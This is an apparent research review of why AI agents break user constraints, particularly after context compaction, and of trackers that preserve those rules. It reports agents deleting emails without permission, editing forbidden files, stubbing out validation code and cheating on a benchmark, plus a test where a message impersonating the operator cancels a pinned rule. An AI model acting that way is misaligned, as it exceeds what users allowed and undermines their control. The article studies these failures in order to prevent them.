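- The researchers deleted the model's earlier reasoning after every turn, and the violation rate stayed at 1.9%. The model therefore didn't depend on its old reasoning as a form of memory.
- Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could tell locked files from unlocked ones almost perfectly when asked directly, provided the lock hadn't flipped since the prompt last stated it.
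- In 400 saved situations, giving the model an accurate table of all the locks lowered the violation rate per attempt only from 49% to 32%, while its own reasoning lowered it to 6%. With the table, the model also tried to move more files, so the number of violations rose from 21 to 32.

"Computation" in the paper's title refers to the missing step, in which the model combines the rule with the facts to work out which command is allowed. Longer processing alone doesn't seem to be enough, because replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots didn't help.

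The changes may still have contributed to the errors on unchanged files, since the model never broke the rule before the first flip. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that new information about one file may interfere with the model's use of facts about another, but they didn't test this.

Reasoning didn't always prevent errors when facts changed. In one test, the model correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then the file's status changed to locked. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its old note and in 10 of 75 when it couldn't. With both the note and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 of 75. In all 21, the file's status had also changed earlier, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. An agent's notes can therefore lead it to break a rule if they describe an earlier state of the project.

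The shop's agent probably wouldn't make these mistakes at the same rates. Both models in the study are small, the file system is artificial, and current coding agents usually reason before they act. But those agents also have to track many more facts than the study's four locks.

Models also break conditional rules when the facts don't change. In AGENTIF, o1-mini followed 59.8% of plain constraints but only 37.5% of those with a condition, such as a formatting rule that applies only if the answer contains a table. Qi and colleagues removed the conditions from the conditional constraints that four models had broken, so that the constraints always applied. The models then followed more than 30% of them, which suggests that in those cases they had misjudged whether the condition was met.

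### The pull of the current subtask

When a refund test fails because of the rounding function, the agent's immediate problem is the failing test. It may trace the error message to the function and correct the function without considering the payments rule.

Another of Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments suggests why this would matter. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked, and swapped the model's reasoning between them. When the file was locked but the reasoning came from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, even though the history in the prompt still showed that it was locked. With its own reasoning, the model never moved the file. When they instead edited only the reasoning's statements about the lock, the action changed in just one case. The model seems to have acted on the plan in the reasoning rather than on the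 individual facts mentioned there.

If agents generally work this way, an agent could state a rule correctly and then break it because its plan doesn't account for the rule. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in agents that write programs to control a robot arm. Each of the 32 tasks combines a goal, such as moving an object, with an obstacle that the robot must not touch. The agent identifies the obstacle and restates the rule in its reasoning, but plans the shortest route to the goal and often hits the obstacle.

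With GPT-6 Astra as the model, the agent left the obstacle undisturbed in only about 34% of runs. Xu and colleagues added software that checks each planned route against the obstacle's position and makes the agent replan if they overlap. The software also chooses a safer grip angle when the obstacle is close. The share of runs without a collision rose to 91.9%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent treats the goal as its only real priority. Their results also fit a simpler explanation: the agent tried to find a clear route but couldn't. They write that the model has "no notion" of a path around the obstacle. The added software also raised the success rate on the goal from 50.0% to 81.2%, so it must have done more than remind the agent of a neglected rule. Some of the collisions were probably execution errors.

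Lack of skill can't explain why a coding agent edits a forbidden file, since leaving a file alone takes no skill. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which an agent was told "Do NOT modify any existing code" but changed core configuration files, and the system then failed to start. Another agent got rid of a type error by replacing the code that checked the data with a placeholder, which also removed a safeguard the developer presumably wanted. Neither incident shows what the model considered before acting, and a collection of failures can't show how often agents avoid these mistakes in similar situations.

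The office agents that never used a forbidden tool had instructions for the item they couldn't finish, so they could obey the rule and still complete the current step. The shop developer's original request includes no such instructions. As long as the refund test fails because of payments code, the agent can't both obey the rule and repair every test, and the failing test is the latest thing in its context.

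## Constraints lost when the agent's history is summarised or handed on

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let the agent program OpenClaw loose on her email inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting her emails anyway. She described this in a post on X, and the headline of Business Insider's report quotes her as saying that she had to run to her Mac mini. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, the agent reportedly began deleting after her large inbox had triggered a compaction. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built the HORIZON benchmark.)

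If the summary left out Yue's instruction, the agent no longer had it when it chose to delete. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since agents also break rules that are still in their context.

### What happens during a compaction

The details differ between harnesses, but a typical compaction goes like this:

1. When the history fills 90% to 95% of the context window, most harnesses ask a model for a summary, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. This is usually the same model that is doing the work.
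2. The model writes the summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, language models turned about 100,000 tokens of history into roughly 350 to 860 tokens.
3. The agent continues from the summary and from anything the harness loads separately, such as a rule file.

After fifty minutes of work on the shop's tests, the summary might read: "Goal: clean up the test suite. Eight of nine failing tests repaired. Next: fix the refund test, which fails because a payments function rounds a sum wrongly." This summary is accurate and useful, but it gives an agent starting from it a good reason to edit the payments function and no sign that it shouldn't.

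The wording of the summary request partly explains why goals tend to survive summarisation better than prohibitions. In Anthropic's default prompt for developers, the summary's purpose is to "provide continuity" so that the model can make progress on the task. The suggested contents are the current state, the next steps and what the model has learned. Progress is hard to describe without mentioning the goal, which shows up in almost every tool call. But a prohibition that the agent has obeyed produces no changed files, test results or next steps to report, so the model can easily leave it out.

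Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a constraint, though not correctly. This hypothesis fits their finding that summaries often lose constraints even when the model is prompted to include them. The summarisation prompt in OpenCode, the open-source coding harness they used, lists "constraints, or preferences that should persist" among the things to include.

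An agent can also recover a forgotten goal more easily than a forgotten limit. If the summary leaves out which tests fail, the agent can run them again, but it couldn't learn from the project's files that the developer had put payments off limits.

### An inbox with a delete button

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce what happened to Yue. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to review them all and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had a working delete tool. A script repeatedly sent it messages to continue, but none gave it permission to delete anything. The emails totalled about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history when it passed 100,000.

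The researchers made 20 summaries in this way and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." In 30 of the 100 resulting sessions, the agent deleted at least one email. It had deleted none before the compaction.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary omitted the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. However, the 100 sessions come from only 20 histories, none of which contained a deletion before the compaction. By the formula used earlier for the office agents, this is compatible with a true rate of deletion before the compaction of up to about 14%. The agent had also read most of the inbox by the time of the compaction, which may have made deleting seem like the natural next step.

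In the session that the paper describes in most detail, the summary also changed the goal. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. This may be why the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30, when the instruction was restated in the first message after the compaction. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

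### When the rule is missing from the summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine workplace rules. In each session, the agent first received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then worked through harmless tasks until the harness compacted the history. Finally, it received a request that the rule forbade, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect.

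No agent broke the rule in the 189 sessions where the full history contained it. After a compaction, agents broke it in 30% of sessions. Agents that had never received the rule did what it forbade in 47% of sessions, so a single compaction removed about two-thirds of the rule's effect. Some of this loss occurred because Chen asked for very short summaries. When he varied the length, 88% of the rules survived in summaries of 300 words and 23% in summaries of 15 words.

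The rate also varied widely between models. After a compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none. Chen points out that DeepSeek did worse than when it had never received the rule (59% versus 37%), and suggests that the summary made the forbidden task look normal. With 27 sessions in each group, the difference is 16 violations versus 10, which could be chance.

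Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, and the other four forbade things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company policies and by 6 for the others. The shop developer's payments rule is like the company policies, because models don't generally refuse to edit payments code. Once the rule is lost, their training is unlikely to keep them from editing it.

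To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary left it out and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. The model also never broke the rule with a long history that hadn't been compacted, so length alone doesn't explain the violations.

He then had three models write summaries for each other, using only the company policies. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent broke the rule:

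| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed very reliable, but with a summary by DeepSeek it broke the rule about half the time. Averaged over the table, the violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model writes the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acts. Each cell contains only 15 sessions, so these figures are rough. Still, a developer who has a cheaper model write the summaries may be changing how well the agent follows its rules.

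*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries that kept the operator's constraints with summaries that left them out. The researchers ran five models in simulated workplaces, where the agent had a legitimate task and a permitted way to complete it, but could also take an action the operator had forbidden. The agents took the forbidden action in none of the 100 sessions where the summary kept the constraints, and in 87 of the 100 where it didn't. The researchers removed the constraints deliberately, so the study measures how often agents took the forbidden action once the constraints were missing, not how often summaries omit them.

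### Lost rules in less artificial settings

In these experiments, the agent's task leads directly to the forbidden action, and in Chen's sessions someone asks for it. But a rule lost from a real session may never matter again, or the agent may happen to follow it anyway.

Salle and colleagues looked for violations in two more natural settings. One was ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent has to rebuild an existing program without copying or wrapping the original or using the internet. The other was a sample of 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the collection described earlier. A language model extracted 269 constraints that the users had given before a compaction, then checked whether the next summary contained each one and what the agent did afterwards.

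The table compares the violation rates in all four studies. Chen's figures come from 81 sessions in which three model judges voted on whether the rule had survived:

| Study | Rule missing from the summary | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, simulated workplaces | 87% | 0% |
| Chen, workplace rules | 40% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 37% | 8% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 29% | 19% |
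| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench, per rule and compaction | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Every difference is in the same direction, but the last two are small enough to be chance. In the real sessions, half of the lost constraints never came up again. Agents broke 7 of the 24 that did, which is the 29%. They also broke 26 constraints that were still in the summary, because many more constraints survived than disappeared. So in these sessions, most of the violations after a compaction were not caused by a missing rule.

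In most of the ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it started before the first compaction. The two GPT models in the same comparison mostly started afterwards, typically when the latest summary no longer contained the rule. But their summaries left out most of the rules nearly every time, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

An agent can also follow a rule less reliably before any compaction. Wang and colleagues took six rules, such as "draft emails but don't send them", and let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to a request where the rule mattered. The model complied in 27.8% of cases when nobody had stated the rule, and in 73.4% when the rule stood at the start of a 100,000-token history. After the harness compacted that history, compliance fell to 31.8%, close to the rate without the rule. When the researchers added the rule after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7%.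 A short summary followed by the rule may therefore serve the user better than the full history, at least with this model.

### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Wang and colleagues report that compaction kept 17% of constraints on average. Salle and colleagues found that it kept 81% in real sessions, or 75.5% with a second model as judge. Both results can be right because the two studies used different models, prompts and histories.

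The 17% averages eight methods over three kinds of history. Two of the methods don't ask a language model for a summary at all. One keeps only the five most recent messages and the other deletes words that seem unimportant, and both lost practically every constraint. The average without them is about 23%. The remaining methods differ a lot, as these figures for two of the models show:

| Model and prompt | Agent work | Web research | Chats |
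|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a heading for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a heading for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the constraints on average and the open models about 9%, although GPT-5.4-mini's histories were more than twice as long. Salle and colleagues' results on ProgramBench show an equally large gap between models given the same prompt and the same three rules. Across all compactions, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules, those by GPT-5.4 41% and those by GPT-5.3-Codex 9%. The real sessions came from Claude Code, so the model may explain much of why its summaries did better.

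The prompt also matters, but its effect varies. A separate heading for constraints raised GPT-5.4-mini's result on web research from 26% to 98% but lowered its result on chats from 28% to 7%. The reason is unclear, but the chat histories contain hundreds of user messages on different topics, which may make it hard to tell which old instructions still apply.

The way Wang and colleagues built the histories probably explains a lot of the remaining gap. They wrote 15 constraints, such as "use metric, not imperial", and added one at a time to the first message of an existing history. Each chat history consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined together. A constraint about units has no connection with most of what follows, and nobody mentions it again. When they put the constraint in the last message before the compaction, gpt-oss-120b with the constraints heading kept it 80% of the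 time in agent work, up from 36%. Real users give instructions throughout a session, so some instructions will be recent when the harness compacts the history.

The length of the history also affects how many constraints are kept. With histories of 10,000 tokens, the better methods kept around 90% of the constraints in agent work. Summaries stay about the same length however long the history is, so a larger share of a longer history is left out.

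Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to be retained by how they phrase it. For gpt-oss-120b with the general prompt, calling the constraint important and stating that it applied for the rest of the session raised retention from 9% to 24%. Repeating it also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions, far more than most users would tolerate.

Finally, the two studies count different things as constraints. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions are feature requirements, which describe what the agent should build, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of these. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of scope exclusions (limits on what the agent may change, such as the payments rule). These last two groups are closer to what Wang and colleagues tested, and Claude Code's summaries kept about 64% of them, not 81%.

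These percentages are imprecise. Of the 39 instructions about how to work, 14 disappeared, so the true rate of loss could be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. The second judge also found that both groups fared much worse than feature requirements, but it ranked the two groups in the opposite order.

A final comparison suggests that the type of constraint doesn't fully explain the losses. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, along with the agents' work on those problems. These constraints were part of the task from the start, as in the real sessions, yet no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for GPT-5.4-mini on this set, so the low figure may mostly reflect weaker models. They also kept over 90% of their 15 constraints by storing them outside the summary, so losses on this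 scale aren't inevitable.

The real sessions are probably the better guide for a developer using a current coding agent. They suggest that a prohibition has roughly a one-in-three chance of disappearing at each compaction, and a higher chance if a weaker model writes the summary.

### Several compactions in a row

A long task can go through many compactions. In Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run when the harness compacted the history at 160,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five. The second summary is based on the first, so a constraint missing from the first can return only if someone restates it or the agent finds it in a file.

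If each compaction keeps a share $s$ of the constraints that are still there, the share left after $n$ compactions is

$$s^n.$$

Applied to the real sessions, where the researchers examined one summary for each constraint, this gives the following estimates:

| Type of constraint | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirements | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| All constraints | 81% | 53% | 35% |
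| Scope exclusions | 63% | 25% | 10% |

After five compactions, the agent would still have most of its description of the product but only one in ten of the limits on what it may touch.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many safety rules remain after repeated compaction. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact 20 agent configurations from public software projects, using the prompt behind Claude Code's compaction command. The model compacted each configuration five times, halving its length each time. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% remained.

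At a constant rate, only $0.53^5$, or about 4%, of the rules would have survived all five rounds. The observed 10% means that each later round kept about 66% of the remaining rules on average, compared with 53% in the first. One likely reason is that some rules are easier to lose than others. Suppose half of the rules have a 72% chance of surviving each round and the other half a 34% chance. Then 53% survive the first round and about 10% survive all five, as in the experiment. Most of the easily lost rules disappear early, so later rounds keep a larger share of what remains. If the same is true of real sessions, the estimates in the table are too low for the later compactions.

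The experiment differs from ordinary use in two ways. The researchers cut each output to the permitted length before counting the rules, so some rules were lost because the output was too long, not because the model had omitted them. The configurations were also standing files, which Claude Code reloads after a compaction. The result is therefore more relevant to rules that a user gives in the conversation, if summarising affects those in the same way.

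Two other experiments also found that results worsened with repeated compaction. In Chen's sessions, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four compactions. On ProgramBench, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Salle and colleagues attribute this increase to accumulated losses, but part of it must come from a change in which models produced the summaries. The GPT models dropped more rules than Claude from the start, and because they compacted far more often, they produced a growing share of the later summaries.

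Developers may not notice when an agent forgets this much. The benchmark scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed with the number of compactions. Both models could reread their own files and carry on, so the finished work gave little indication that the rules had been lost.

### Stored memories

Many agents can save notes and load them in a later session. The shop developer might rely on this and tell her agent to remember that payments is off limits. The rule can still get lost, either because the harness never loads the note or at some point after it does.

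Chen tested the first possibility by giving three models the same company policies in different ways and then compacting the history. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the policy came in a user instruction, 45 when it came from the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. They didn't rise when it was in the system message, a block of general instructions that the harness did not compact. A memory entry gave almost no protection because, once loaded, it became part of the history. An agent could load it again after each compaction, but it would need a reason to.

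The second possibility arises when the memory is too large to load in full. The harness then searches it for entries that resemble the current task. Zerhoudi and colleagues mixed 33 passages of a shop's customer service policy with 1,000 scientific documents and ran 50 searches. About 12 rules applied to each search on average. The table shows how many of those rules the search returned:

| Search method | In the top 10 | In the top 20 | In the top 50 |
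|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 38% | 43% | 49% |
| Matching meaning | 45% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing from 100 candidates | 47% | 61% | 73% |

A perfect search could return all 12 rules in 20 results, though not in ten. The methods missed many of them because they rank entries by similarity to the question, and a rule can apply to a task without resembling it. For example, a search for "refund test rounds the total wrongly" may return three old notes about rounding ahead of "do not touch the payments module".

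The task is probably easier in the experiment than in practice, because scientific papers are very different from a shop's refund policy. In a real project, the rules would be mixed in with thousands of notes about the same code.

### Instructions passed to subagents

A main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, another agent that works in its own context window and reports back. The shop's agent might start one to repair the basket tests and another to repair the refund tests. Unless the harness loads the developer's rules for every subagent, each one receives only the instructions the main agent writes.

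Those instructions resemble a compaction summary. The main agent describes what the subagent needs for its part of the job, and "repair the failing refund tests" describes the work well enough. The main agent can easily leave out the payments rule, particularly if it hasn't yet discovered that a refund test fails because of payments code. The subagent's report also condenses a longer history. If the report includes the fact that the refund tests now pass but not which files changed, the main agent can't notice the violation even if it still has the rule.

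The closest measurement comes from an experiment in which Zerhoudi and colleagues divided 200 agent configurations into parts, each at most a quarter of the original length. They then looked for parts that contained material covered by a rule but not the rule itself. When they divided the text by length, 32% of the parts on average had this problem, and 93% of the configurations had at least one such part. Dividing it by section heading lowered these figures to 13% and 40%.

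A main agent would probably do better than a mechanical split, because it can see that a rule applies to more than one part of a job. It could also do worse if it shortens the instructions when rewriting them, whereas the mechanical split kept the original wording. Salle and colleagues mention subagents as a way to keep the main agent's history short enough to avoid compaction, but leave a comparison to future work. That comparison would need to count the rules that never reach the subagents as well as those that survive in the main agent's context.

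## Keeping track of constraints during a task

A harness can keep the user's rules in a separate list and add the list to the model's context after each compaction, rather than relying on a summary to preserve them. Adding the list before any compaction could also help, by repeating an old rule close to the latest test results.

### How a tracker would work

A tracker would run each time the user sends a message, probably as a small language model with some ordinary code around it:

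1. It looks for constraints in the new message and separates them from the goal. "Clean up the test suite" is the goal, and "do not touch the payments module" is a constraint.
2. It stores each constraint with the user's exact words, its scope (what it covers) and its end condition (when it stops applying).
3. It compares the message with the constraints already on the list. If the user has changed one, it updates the entry. If she has withdrawn one, or the end condition has been met, it takes the entry out of force.
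4. It puts the constraints still in force in front of the model after each compaction, and in the instructions for each subagent.

The instruction's exact words matter because the tracker may record the wrong scope. If it records "payments folder" but the rounding function is in a shared folder, an agent that can also see the original words, "payments module", has a chance to notice the mistake.

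In the shop developer's session, the list might change like this:

| Event | What the tracker does | What the agent may not edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the test suite, but do not touch the payments module." | Adds the rule | Anything in payments |
| "Show me the slowest tests." | Nothing, because this is a one-off request | Anything in payments |
| The harness compacts the history | Adds the rule after the summary | Anything in payments |
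| "You can fix rounding.py in payments, but leave the rest alone." | Adds an exception to the rule | Anything in payments except rounding.py |
| "The other team has merged, so payments is open again." | Withdraws the rule | Nothing |

If $P$ is the set of files in the payments module, the forbidden set is first $P$, then $P \setminus \{\text{rounding.py}\}$, and finally empty.

The permission for one file is the hardest step. Treating it as a withdrawal of the constraint would open the whole module to edits, and ignoring it would leave the refund test broken. A tracker that only adds entries lists both "do not touch the payments module" and "you can fix rounding.py", so the model has to work out that the second is an exception to the first. The scope of the permission is also unclear. "Fix" probably covers the rounding error but not a rewrite of the file, so the agent should ask before doing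 more.

Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure, but mostly to see whether rules survive, not whether a tracker updates them correctly.

### Restating and extracting rules

The simplest method is for the user to repeat the rule. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. But users can do this only if they notice the compaction and remember all their rules.

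Another easy method is to ask the model to include the constraints in its summary. Wang and colleagues, who ran the inbox experiment, added a sentence to Anthropic's default summary prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. In long chat histories, the share of constraints that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B.

They got much better results by taking the job away from the summariser. A separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message along with the agent's previous reply, which helps it interpret phrases like "do that going forward". It adds any new constraint to a list, and the harness appends the list to the summary. The table shows averages over six compaction methods:

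| | Agent work | Web research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints kept by the summary | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Constraints kept by the extractor | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Compliance with the summary alone | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Compliance with the extractor's list added | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |
| Compliance with the original constraint added | 98.4% | 96.0% | 94.4% |

The researchers measured compliance by having a model choose between two responses, one of which broke the constraint. With no constraint in the history, the model chose the compliant response about half the time, so a result of 54% means that the summary alone had very little effect. This baseline also explains how compliance can be higher than retention.

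The extractor is cheap to run. It needed at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history, and it works with any summariser.

However, the test constraints were unusually easy to recognise, because each began with "For the rest of this session". The extractor is instructed to store an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after the user moved on to an unrelated question, and to discard uncertain cases. It might therefore discard the payments rule, since the developer attached that rule to one particular job. The extractor also did worst on constraints about actions, which are the most likely to prevent damage. It kept 82.7% of them in chats.

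Its extractor also only adds new constraints to the list, skipping duplicates, and never removes old ones. The old prohibition would still be on the list after the developer reopened payments.

### Pinning rules and sorting the history

Chen tested a similar method, called constraint pinning, on the workplace rules from his compaction experiments. The harness copies each rule into a protected area that it leaves out of compaction, then inserts the rule word for word after each compaction. The violation rate fell from 30% to zero across seven models. It was zero again in a larger repetition with five of the models, with a 95% confidence interval up to 1.4%.

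A pinned rule took about 47 tokens. Twenty rules of that length would take about 940, which is under 1% of a 100,000-token history.

Pinning didn't make the agents overly cautious either. Chen also gave them permitted versions of the same tasks, such as emailing someone inside the company. The agents completed 99% of these when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the ordinary history. Pinning may have helped them distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

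Each of Chen's sessions had one clearly stated rule, so the result shows that a rule on the list works well but gives little evidence of how reliably a harness could find the rules in an ordinary conversation.

Zerhoudi and colleagues replace the summary with a method called TypeCompact, which sorts each item in the agent's stored knowledge into one of five types. It keeps constraints and procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. In the shop's project, it would keep the payments rule and the command for running the refund tests, but not how the agent repaired the basket tests. If the protected items exceed the length limit, TypeCompact reports the result as unsafe.

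They compared it with Claude Code's compaction prompt on 20 agent configurations. The table shows the share of constraints that survived:

| Length after compaction | TypeCompact | Claude Code's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 53% |
| 25% | 95% | 39% |
| 10% | 80% | 24% |

After five rounds, TypeCompact still had 96% of the constraints, compared with 10% for Claude Code's prompt.

These figures count only the rules that the classifier labelled as constraints, so a rule it missed doesn't lower the score. The paper acknowledges that the high retention follows from the design. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the best version of their classifier finds 93% of the rules. At that rate, the 80% in the last row would become about 74%.

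Sorting by type also means deciding for the user what can be dropped. At 50% length, TypeCompact kept only about half of the preferences, a category that includes "use 2-space indentation". A developer who had asked for that twice might well consider it a rule rather than a preference.

### Keeping the original request

A harness can avoid classification by keeping the user's first message. Chen found no violations when compaction kept the oldest and newest parts of the history, compared with violation rates of 26% when a model summarized the history and 38% when only the newest part was kept. But his sessions always began with the rule, and this method would not protect a rule given in the middle of a session.

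*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for everyday work and study tasks that keeps the original request. As a final check, the harness compares the finished product with the request and repairs anything missing. On 104 tasks, adding this check raised the average score from 0.771 to 0.804.

The improvement may be partly luck. The harness made repairs in only 3.9% of cases, or about four tasks. Those repairs could account for the whole gain only if they turned nearly worthless results into nearly perfect ones. A final check also works better for requirements than for prohibitions. It can add a chart missing from a report, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting emails.

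### A rule can be in view and still be broken

Even a perfect tracker only ensures that the agent retains a constraint, and the agent may still break it. In Wang and colleagues' two-choice test, the model broke between 1.6% and 5.6% of constraints placed directly after the summary. The agent deleted emails in 13% of the inbox sessions, where the rule was also restated.

One reason for the higher figure may be that an inbox session contains many decisions. In the free-response test described earlier, the same model complied 99.7% of the time with a rule placed after the summary. At that rate, an agent facing 46 independent decisions would break the rule at least once in about 13% of sessions:

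$$1 - 0.997^{46} \approx 0.13.$$

The two tests used different tasks, so the match is only illustrative. A summary that changes the goal may also contribute, so a tracker should probably keep the goal in the user's words too.

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a running list more directly. The benchmark has 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit, with dozens of hidden constraints. The agent proposes a plan, and a simulated user reveals only the constraints that the plan violates. The agent revises the plan until it satisfies them all or the attempt ends.

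Models often broke constraints they had already seen. Across ten models, this happened about 0.8 times per task on average, and 17.91% of tasks ended early because the agent kept repeating old violations.

The researchers then gave four of the models a list of every revealed constraint at each turn. The share of tasks that ended with a plan satisfying all constraints typically rose by 5% to 15%. Accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models.

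Liu and colleagues fairly conclude that the list only partly solves the problem, but the accuracy figure understates how much it helped models satisfy constraints. To count as accurate, a plan also needed good ratings for safety, effectiveness and similar qualities. Without the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 91% of tasks with a plan that satisfied the constraints, but only 35% with one that also met the quality standard. A list of constraints doesn't supply the knowledge needed to write a good plan, such as how to get wrinkles out of a suit without an iron.

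The simulated user had already stated the constraints in the conversation, so the list helped by repeating them, not by restoring lost text. This suggests a tracker would be somewhat useful even in sessions without compaction.

Listing a constraint doesn't tell the model everything it covers. Models repeated violations of the user's constraints more often than violations of physical ones. A physical constraint might be that there is no iron at home, while a user's constraint might be a worry about tools that generate high heat. That worry rules out an iron, a hair dryer and perhaps a steamer, and the model has to work this out for each plan.

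New feedback can also lead a model to neglect earlier constraints. When Liu and colleagues told models which aspects of a plan had received poor ratings, accuracy improved by around 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied all constraints fell by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two proprietary ones. An agent should probably recheck every constraint after each revision, even if the revision seems unrelated to them.

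Retaining more constraints may also improve an agent's behaviour only slightly. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested agents on 200 medical scenarios in which drug warnings determined whether the agent should refuse a request. TypeCompact kept 95.5% of the warnings and a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 81.0%, yet the gap in correct choices was smaller, at 97.0% of scenarios with TypeCompact and 92.5% with the summary. Cutting off the end of the text did about as well as TypeCompact.

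### What a list can't easily hold

A tracker can store only what it recognises as a rule. The shop developer never told the agent not to delete failing tests, so the tracker has nothing to extract. Chen explicitly excludes such implicit constraints from his method.

Some rules are phrased as facts. "The payments module is frozen until Friday" contains no "do not", so a simple keyword search would probably miss it. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in several grammatical forms. When the rules were phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62% of them as constraints, and a keyword method recognised none. The model recognised 90% when it was asked instead whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe. A developer could make the payments rule clearer by adding "so don't edit it".

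Friday's freeze also has an end condition, so the tracker needs the date. "Until the other team has merged" is harder to track because the merge may never appear in the chat. If the tracker can't check for it, the rule stays in force after it should have ended, and the agent leaves work undone. A permission that stays in force too long is more dangerous. If the developer allows one edit to rounding.py and the tracker never closes the exception, the agent may edit the file again next week.

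Rules can also conflict, and a later instruction doesn't always replace an earlier one, because who gave an instruction matters more than when they gave it. Chen tested what happens when text in the conversation falsely claims to cancel a pinned rule. Such a notice in a tool's output led to violations in 2% of sessions. A recent message impersonating the operator, the person or company in charge of the agent, raised this to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that the conversation couldn't override lowered the rate only to 10%.

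A tracker can avoid part of this problem by accepting changes only from messages that the harness has verified came from the user. This protects only the list, so the model may still rely on the false message when it chooses an action.

Finally, the list of constraints may become too long. Chen found no violations when he pinned the relevant rule among 15 others, but those agents had a single decision to make, and only one rule applied to it. Models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows, so a tracker that stores every passing preference could make an agent less likely to follow the important rules.

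One solution is to show the model only the rules whose scope matches the current step. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried this with their mixture of customer service rules and scientific documents. Their method ranks rules with a matching topic label first. It found 96% of the applicable rules within 20 results, compared with 67% for an ordinary search by meaning. However, the same labels determined which rules counted as applicable, so these figures hold only if the labels are right. The payments rule would need a label that matches "refund test" as well as "payments".

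Scope labels can also help with subagents. When Zerhoudi and colleagues divided agent configurations into parts and copied each rule into every part it covered, no part lacked a rule it needed. Copying increased the total length by 14.5% on average, though most configurations needed no copies.

### What current agents do at compaction

Coding agents are generally less likely to lose instructions in standing rule files than instructions given in the chat. Claude Code, for example, reloads CLAUDE.md after it compacts the conversation, but it keeps a chat instruction only if the summary mentions it.

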